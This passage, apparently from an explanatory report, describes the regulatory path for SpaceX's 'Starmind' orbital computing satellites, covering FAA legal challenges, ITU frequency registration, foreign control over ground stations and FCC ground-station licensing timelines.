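Each request to raise the limits would give opponents another decision to challenge, but their record in court is poor here too. Environmental groups sued in 2023 over the FAA's review of Starship in Texas, and a federal judge ruled for the agency in 2025. Opponents would have even fewer grounds for a challenge if the FAA finalizes its proposal to waive some environmental rules at launch sites.

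### International registration

To register Starmind's frequencies with the ITU, SpaceX needs the FCC to submit the technical details on behalf of the United States. ITU staff check the details against the international radio rules and publish them. Countries whose systems might suffer interference can then ask to coordinate. When this process is finished, the ITU records the frequencies in its register.

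Registration with the ITU normally helps an operator claim protection from systems that other countries file later. It is worth less to SpaceX because Starmind's radios have no protection. The ITU has no power to cancel an American license, so foreign opponents can't overturn the FCC's decision there.

The process does not have to delay the first satellites either. The FCC let SpaceX begin operating Gen2 before the ITU had finished checking that the system met limits designed to protect geostationary satellites. In its January order, the FCC still required SpaceX to share the data behind its calculations until the ITU issued its finding for all the authorized satellites. Those limits do not apply to the two frequency ranges authorized for Starmind, so SpaceX should not need the same finding for it.

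### Ground stations at home and abroad

Other countries can refuse to license ground stations on their territory, but they can't stop Starmind satellites from passing overhead, because national airspace does not extend into orbit.

This gives governments little control over the computing, because customers' data would travel through Starlink. Starlink needs a country's approval to serve people there through dishes, but a customer in a country that hasn't approved it could still send work to Starmind over the ordinary internet, through a Starlink ground station in a country that allows one. A government that objects to Starmind would have to block the traffic or forbid companies to buy the service, under its internet and trade laws.

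Foreign consent could matter in practice for the backup radio. A satellite in low orbit stays within reach of one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. SpaceX would want stations in many places to regain control of a failing satellite quickly, and each one outside the United States would need the host country's permission to transmit.

In the United States, the Space Bureau licenses ground stations separately from satellites. SpaceX may be able to use stations it already has, since Starlink is authorized to use both of Starmind's frequency ranges. It would still need the bureau's permission to use those stations with a different satellite system.

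That is usually a much smaller matter than licensing a constellation, but it can take longer. An April issue of the FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026) lists a license for a single transportable ground station, which the bureau granted almost 21 months after the application. Licensing Starmind took about half as long. The bureau can also grant temporary permission on the day a company applies, as it did for SpaceX's Starlink on 28 July.
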